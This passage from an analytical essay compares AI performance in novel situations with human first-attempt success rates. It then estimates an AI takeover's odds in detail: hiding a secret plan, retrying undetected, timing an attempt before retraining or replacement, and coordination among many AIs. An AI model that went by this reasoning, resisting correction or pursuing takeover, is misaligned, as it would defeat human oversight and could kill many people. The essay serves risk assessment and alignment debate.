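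In a second phase later that year, with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic found that it helped to make the model follow a procedure, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting anything to a customer. But when an employee proposed a contract to buy onions at a fixed price in the future, the model responded enthusiastically until somebody mentioned that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. The model had almost certainly read about this law, and would probably have described it correctly if asked. Like the students who memorised the story of the general and the fortress, it didn't use that knowledge when it was needed.

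A game of *Civilization VI* went wrong in a similar way. Players build up a country over several hundred turns and can win through science, conquest, religion, diplomacy or culture. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* is by a developer who works on AI for governments. He had earlier tested models on 3,497 multiple-choice questions about British law and government, and GPT-5 answered 99.26% correctly. He concluded that he had mistaken recall for reasoning, so he built 76 software tools that let an agent play the game.

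By the middle of one game, the agent had strong trade and alliances on every border and was close to winning through diplomacy. French culture had been spreading through every city on the map for about a hundred turns, but the agent hadn't noticed. By the time it did, it could no longer stop France peacefully. The agent built two nuclear weapons and destroyed Toulouse, but France still won.

Players have written a great deal about Civilization, including how a cultural victory works, so the danger wasn't new to the agent, but it had to think to check for it. The game showed the agent nothing unless it asked, and its basic overview was four lines of text. A human player sees the whole map and hears notifications, so the comparison with people is uneven. This is also one person's account of one game. Still, as with the chief executive and the shopkeeper, the model did well on what it was already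 attending to and badly on something it hadn't thought to check.

### Crises that nobody can mark

In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 simulated crises. On each turn a model judged the situation, predicted what its rival would do, and chose what to announce and what to do. In 95% of the crises at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, and no model ever chose to give way. GPT-5.2 was restrained when a crisis had no fixed end, but was much more aggressive and won far more often when given a deadline.

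The models had clearly been trained on writing about deterrence, and their reasoning drew on ideas that strategists developed during the Cold War. It is hard to say whether they did well. Payne's game had winners, but winning a simulated crisis by using nuclear weapons is not obviously good judgement. Real leaders have been through several nuclear crises since 1945 without anyone using a nuclear weapon, but they knew that a mistake might kill them and their families. Neither the models nor people playing war games face that risk.

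In a better comparison with humans, a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models broadly agreed on what to do, but differed a good deal in the particular actions they chose. Because the crisis was fictional, the study can't show which of them was right.

### Forecasting

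Forecasting deals with real events, and a question about next month is new to everyone. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a tournament every season, the Metaculus Cup, in which entrants give probabilities for dozens of events and update them as news arrives. An AI system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer of 2025, and an AI system won one of the cups in 2026.

This seems to contradict Green and Armstrong's finding that experts barely beat guesswork in forecasting conflicts. But those experts answered once, from a short description, while entrants in the Cup can read the news every day and revise their forecasts. A program can do that for every question without getting tired, which probably accounts for some of its advantage. It may also have practised on thousands of past questions whose answers its developers know.

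A single tournament has few questions, so luck plays a part in who comes first. Most of the human entrants are volunteers with other commitments. A forecaster can also predict an event correctly without being able to change it.

### Can a language model make a breakthrough?

*Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper in a journal issue on whether AI can do strategy, makes the most direct argument that language models can't go beyond what they have read. It holds that breakthroughs in science and strategy are currently out of reach for language models because of how they work. A model gives a high probability to continuations that often appeared in its training text, and the software usually picks among the most probable ones. New ideas tend to be rare combinations of existing ideas, so they seldom come up. According to the paper, a model is very good at stating what people have typically said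 about a subject, which is what most office work needs.

This explains a lot of dull business advice, but a model can still reach something new through a long chain of ordinary steps. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and the model gives the right step a probability of 50% each time. No single step is unusual, yet the model would produce the whole proof only about once in a million attempts. If it had a way to recognise a correct step or score a finished proof, it could find the proof much sooner. Reinforcement learning can also teach it steps that people rarely wrote down.

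Mathematics is a good place to test the claim, since a correct proof of an open problem is certainly new. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left about a thousand problems, and many are still open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. It had actually found already published solutions that the keeper of the list of problems didn't know about, which is a good example of what wide reading can do, but not of discovery.

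Since then models, including GPT-6 Astra, have solved Erdős problems that nobody had solved before. OpenAI also credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks from the 1970s. Roughly, it asks whether every network that stays connected when any one link is removed has a set of loops that together pass along each link exactly twice. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says the model has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. These are a company's claims about its own products, and "helped" could mean that people did much of the work. But mathematicians can check a proof line by line, so false claims of this kind should not last long.

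So *Mean Articulation Machines* is wrong if "breakthrough" includes solving a famous open problem. A defender could answer that somebody else had already posed these problems, and that coming up with a new concept, as Einstein did, is harder. That is a reasonable distinction, and no model is known to have done anything comparable. The paper has a stronger case about business than about mathematics. By its definition, a strategy gives a company an advantage only if competitors aren't pursuing the same one, and companies that ask similar models may get similar advice.

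### Feedback or familiarity?

*ARC-AGI-3* proposes that reasoning models can take over a kind of work only if they know enough about the field and the field has an exact way to check answers. It adds that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the field in this way. That seems too generous to people, since bridge players had trouble with a new rule and Liu and colleagues' players relied on comparisons to video games.

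The second condition fits the results well. Models have done best on new problems where they could quickly find out whether they were right, as in a puzzle game where each action has a visible effect, or in mathematics when a checker can reject a false step. They have done worst on subjects they have read plenty about, such as shopkeeping and Civilization, when signs of a mistake came late or the model had to look for them. Familiarity therefore seems to matter less than quick feedback, since otherwise a model should run a shop better than it plays a game nobody has described.

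But familiarity matters when a model has to answer at once. In the chess and programming experiments, researchers kept the rules or the problems the same and only made the material less familiar, and scores fell sharply. This is probably because a model relies on patterns it has seen when it can't try something and check the result. When it can, it can make up for much of what it doesn't know.

Feedback alone wasn't enough either. The ARC-AGI-3 games responded to actions the same way in March as in September, but the best model in March scored 0.50%. What changed was how well the models could use what they saw and whether the software let them remember it.

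Models have probably also had more practice on tasks that a computer can mark, so when they do well with fast feedback, the reason may be that practice rather than any help the feedback gives during the attempt. A good experiment would have models and people play the same unfamiliar game and vary how soon they learn the effects of their moves. Nobody seems to have done this.

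## Which human success rate, if any, fits an AI's first attempt?

Models can learn a strange puzzle game in fewer moves than people, yet they have overlooked obvious dangers while running a shop or a simulated country. So it is hard to know which people to compare an AI with when estimating its chance of succeeding at something it has never tried. Forecasters call the group of past cases behind such an estimate a *reference class*, and choosing it can affect the estimate more than anything else. In the FAA's record of new rockets, for example, experienced developers succeeded far more often than newcomers.

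### Four candidate answers

Sceptics usually assume the human first-timer's rate. Timothy Lee argued that people learn what works in war or business only by trying, and an AI has tried neither. But the people whose success rates were measured had long practice in most of the skills they needed. An AI without that practice would probably do worse, except in the parts of the job where it has practised more than they had.

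People who say a model has read about every coup tend to favor the *veteran's rate*. Nintil's essay, which supposes a system that knows all public data and forgets nothing, comes close to this view. But the surgical trainees and laser builders show how much a well-read person can still lack. Veterans, like the successful founders Gompers and colleagues studied, probably also owe some of their advantage to reputation, and an AI trying to take power could hardly show partners a record of past successes.

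Another option is to give *each component skill its own rate* and combine them. A former aerospace engineer (by their own account not a very good one) did this in the comments under Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Yudkowsky, who has warned about it for two decades, thought that a cheerful team that ignored most of the ways a space probe can fail would have a chance far below 10% of ever landing one.

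The engineer guessed that such a team had a 6% to 12% chance of getting the rocket's last stage to work and a 2% to 4% chance of building a working lander. Treating the two as independent gave about a 0.3% chance of doing both. The inputs are guesses, but the method suits a model that has a lot of experience with programming and has only read about winning allies. Estimates built up from the parts tend to be too optimistic, though, as the FAA found with rockets.

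Finally, perhaps *no human rate* applies, a view held by people at opposite ends of the debate. Landgrebe and Smith hold that past results guarantee nothing once the mix of situations changes, and Yudkowsky holds that people can't foresee the plans of something much smarter than they are. One of his commenters compared a superintelligence attempting a takeover to an adult playing a single game of chess against a baby, which is easy even though the adult gets only one try. Another replied that a computer can check chess moves before playing them, but nobody understands well how a society will react. This commenter thought the first AI to attempt a takeover would almost certainly be unable to predict those reactions.

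Human success rates are therefore a reasonable starting point for an AI roughly as capable as people, but worthless for one as far ahead of people as an adult is of a baby. An AI that is far ahead in some skills and behind in others is harder to place, and the component approach is at least worth trying there.

### A worked example

The FAA's figures can illustrate how much depends on the choice of human success rate, though they are not an estimate of what any AI could do. Suppose a reader succeeds at a task as often as the newcomers did, 3 times in 11 (27%), and a veteran succeeds as often as the experienced developers did, 13 times in 18 (72%). This assumption is generous to readers, because the newcomers had practised a great deal.

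A model halfway between the two would succeed about 50% of the time. Coups succeed at about the same rate, but the match is only a result of averaging two numbers.

Now suppose that a venture needs four skills in sequence, such as planning, supply, persuasion and command, and that it fails if any one of them fails. If each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, we can multiply the chances:

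| The model's skills | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Veteran in all four | (13/18)⁴ | 27% |
| Veteran in three, reader in one | (13/18)³ × 3/11 | 10% |
| Halfway in all four | 0.497⁴ | 6% |
| Reader in all four | (3/11)⁴ | 0.6% |

One weak skill cuts the veteran's chance from 27% to 10%. Raising that skill to a veteran's level would bring the chance back to 27%, and making the other three skills perfect would do no better. So a model with one serious gap might do best to find a person who can fill it, as new rocket companies do when they hire experienced engineers. But if an AI has a secret plan, anyone it recruits could report it.

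The steps of a real venture are unlikely to be independent. Good judgement about people would help with both persuasion and command, so the two would tend to go well or badly together, and the chance of getting through all four steps would be higher than the table shows. It could not exceed the chance of the weakest step, which is 27% wherever the model is a reader in even one skill. One step can also make another harder. For example, recruiting more allies makes a secret harder to keep, which would push the chance below the table's figures.

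The table also assumes that no step can be retried. If a veteran could notice each failure and retry that step once, with the same odds and independently of the first try, the chance of completing all four steps would rise from 27% to 73%. A reader's chance would rise from 0.6% to about 5%. Whether mistakes can be corrected in time may therefore matter as much as how often they happen. People opposing an AI could also influence whether it has time to correct them.

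The starting figures are also uncertain. With only 11 launches, the 95% confidence interval for the newcomers' success rate runs from 6% to 61%. The chance for a reader in all four skills would then range from almost zero to about 14%.

### Several tries, or several copies

An AI might make more than one attempt, or several AIs might each make one. Three independent tries, each with a 27% chance of success, have a 62% chance of producing at least one success (1 − (8/11)³). But three copies of one model have the same weights and were trained on the same text. If they all share the mistake that makes one of them fail, the chance is still 27%. Three human plotters in three countries would at least make different mistakes. AIs from different companies presumably fall in between, since they were trained on much the same text.

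Each failure may also make the next attempt harder. If each failure halves the next attempt's chance of success, from 27% to 14% to 7%, and the attempts are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 41%. Governments do react strongly to failed coups. After the attempt of July 2016, Turkey's government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. But a plotter who survives a failure may also learn from it, which the calculation leaves out.

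Commenters under Yudkowsky's essay disagreed about how people would respond to a failed takeover by an AI. One doubted that it would lead to any lasting protection. Another thought the response would depend on the number of deaths, and worried that early, clumsy failures would make the danger look ridiculous while teaching later AIs what to avoid. Both the later AIs and the defenders could read about those failures.

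### Choosing when to try

Coup plotters succeed half the time partly because they choose when to act. An AI may be able to do the same, and because it doesn't age, it might wait even longer for a good moment. If so, it would succeed more often than its skill alone would suggest.

Waiting is also risky for an AI, because its developers may retrain it, which could change its goals, or replace it with a newer model. An AI that expects this may prefer a poor chance now to no chance later, so some writers on AI risk expect the first attempts to come early and go badly.

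The first attempt is also likely to come from whichever AI is most overconfident. Suppose that each of twenty AIs has a 30% chance of success, that each estimates its own chance with a typical error of 15 percentage points (one standard deviation of a bell curve), and that each acts only if its estimate is above 60%. Each AI then has about a 2% chance of acting. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one acts is about 37%, and with a hundred AIs it is 90%. The attempt would still succeed only 30% of the time, even though the AI that made it put its chance above 60%. If the AIs were copies that shared every error, they would all make the same choice, and the chance that they acted would be about 2%.

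### Who gets only one try?

Yudkowsky's essay, published on 4 May 2026, is mainly about a different first attempt, humanity's attempt to build a safe superintelligence. He wrote it partly to answer people who say that engineers will learn from weaker AIs first. He accepts that they will learn something, but doubts that it will be enough. An AI that is safe to experiment on couldn't take over if it tried, and a successor that could is in a different situation. If the successor turns against people and wins, they can't correct the mistake.

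He illustrates this with two space probes. In 1982, NASA sent a software update to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so no further correction could reach the lander. In 1993, NASA lost the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that a valve had leaked fuel and oxidiser vapour during eleven months of weightless flight, which tests on Earth couldn't fully reproduce.

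Much of this argument would also apply to an AI preparing to seize power, since any rehearsal it could hide from people would differ from the real attempt. A commenter asked whether the AI would then probably fail on its first attempt, and whether this undermined Yudkowsky's argument. Others gave several answers.

Both sides of every war get only one try, and one side often wins anyway. Germany's attack on France in 1940 was as unrepeatable as France's defence. To win a war, a side only has to make fewer serious mistakes than the other, whereas a space probe has to survive conditions that don't get easier when someone else blunders. This is a good reason not to apply the rocket figures to conflicts, but it doesn't follow that an AI would have a 50% chance. Some wars end in stalemate, and governments rarely fight wars they are sure to lose, so wars tend to be between sides that each had some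 reason for hope.

Another commenter observed that the weaker side has a better chance in a single contest than in a series. A player who wins 60% of single games against an opponent wins a best-of-five match 68% of the time, if the games are independent. So an AI that was cleverer than its opponents would prefer a long series of small contests to one decisive battle.

Others doubted that the AI would have just one try. If nobody noticed a failed attempt, or nobody traced it to the AI, it could try again by another route. One commenter put the likely number of tries between 10 and 1,000, without explaining the figure. Ten independent attempts with a 5% chance each would give about a 40% chance of at least one success. A failed takeover could also kill a great many people, so the AI's success rate isn't the same as the risk to everyone else.

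In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote about the conquistadors in 2020 and now forecasts AI progress, calls a try "critical" if failure would be unacceptable and treats "first" as a matter of degree. A rocket's first flight to orbit is very much a first try if earlier flights never left the atmosphere, while sending new astronauts up in a capsule identical to ten that have already flown safely hardly counts as one.

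Kokotajlo expects people to face several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. He guesses that people would have about a two-thirds chance of getting one such try right if their only handicap were the usual optimism about their own projects. The chance of getting two independent tries right would then be 44%. After adding secrecy, poor understanding of how AI works and competition between companies, he puts the chance of failure under the companies' current plans at 80% or 90%. His overall estimate of disaster is lower, because governments might agree to slow down. The numbers are personal judgements, but they illustrate that people have to succeed at every critical try, while hostile AIs need to succeed only once.

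Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed in the same discussion that there will be critical tries. He thinks the disagreement is about how much preparation with weaker AIs helps. In his view it can substantially change the odds, and Yudkowsky has not dealt with the best reasons for expecting this. The tests of rehearsal in people partly support Marks, since surgical trainees who had practised on a simulator did much better on their first patient. But a hostile AI might hide its behaviour, which a simulator doesn't do.

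The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, points out that having only one try isn't frightening in itself. The first sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since poison would leave no chance to learn from the mistake, but poison is so unlikely that nobody worries. He adds that people landed on the Moon on the first attempt. They did it by practising in safer conditions that were similar enough. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew the lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and came home. In the terms used for the four generals, the Apollo 11 crew were rehearsed first-timers, with much help from people who had already done the earlier parts.

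Carlsmith also distinguishes between kinds of takeover. A single AI might be strong enough to succeed alone, a group might succeed by coordinating, or many AIs might each grab some power at about the same time without a shared plan. He thinks people can and should make sure that no single AI could ever take over, but he finds it harder to rule out takeovers involving many AIs, because people may come to rely on some AIs to restrain others. One AI's attempt could also prompt others to join in, if they expected to share in the victory or to lose their own chance otherwise. The success rate of a lone plotter, human or AI, would then be too low an estimate of the overall chance of a successful takeover.

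### Is the veteran's rate a ceiling?

An AI might do better than any human veteran, who has been the upper end of the scale so far. Chess engines already beat the best human players, but chance may matter too much in war and politics for extra skill to make much difference.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people are already close to the limit of possible performance in some fields, such as forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better at either than trained people, especially teams using simple software. If they are right, a perfectly trained AI general would have roughly the same odds of success as a human veteran.

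The evidence on forecasting is mixed. The AI system that won a Metaculus Cup mostly faced volunteers rather than trained teams. Green and Armstrong's role-playing exercises predicted decisions in conflicts about twice as well as experts did by judgement alone, so unaided experts were far below the accuracy that was possible. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that human teams can use role-play too. Their comparison also makes human success rates harder to apply, because the people opposing an AI would have AI tools of their own.

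In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that the world is too chaotic for anyone to plan far ahead, so extra skill at processing information helps less as plans get longer. People could then use AI for short tasks, where it is strongest, and keep the long-term decisions themselves without much disadvantage.

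The tests of models in new situations partly fit this, since models did better at short card games than at long simulations. But they failed at the long simulations by overlooking things a careful person would have checked, not by reaching the limit of what anyone could predict. Better models might not make those mistakes. A commander also doesn't have to foresee a whole campaign. If an AI reacted a little better than its opponent every day, the advantage might add up without a long-term plan.

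Kokotajlo made this kind of argument from the conquistadors. Besides Cortés and Pizarro, he discussed Afonso de Albuquerque, who used small Portuguese fleets to seize key ports around the Indian Ocean between 1507 and 1515. All three men beat much larger forces within a few decades of each other. He concluded that a modest advantage in technology and cunning can be enough to take over a region, so an AI might not need to be vastly superior to people. Disease helped the Spaniards a great deal, but it can't explain the Portuguese victories.

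None of the three men succeeded in a single attempt. Albuquerque took Goa early in 1510, lost it within months and captured it again in November. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 with heavy losses, and he came back the next year with a much larger native army. Pizarro turned back from two expeditions before he reached Cajamarca. These cases support the claim that a small force can win if it survives its failures, but they are weaker evidence about an actor that gets only one attempt.

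Similar expeditions also failed, including some led by veterans. Hernando de Soto, one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca, landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men, found no empire to seize, and died by the Mississippi three years later. About half of his men got home. A success rate for conquistadors would have to include him and everyone else who set out.

Pedro de Valdivia, another veteran of the wars in Peru, later conquered part of Chile. One of his servants was a captured Mapuche boy named Lautaro, who looked after his horses and learned how the Spaniards fought. Lautaro escaped, taught his people how to beat cavalry, and in 1553 led the force that killed Valdivia. The Mapuche kept most of their land for another three centuries.
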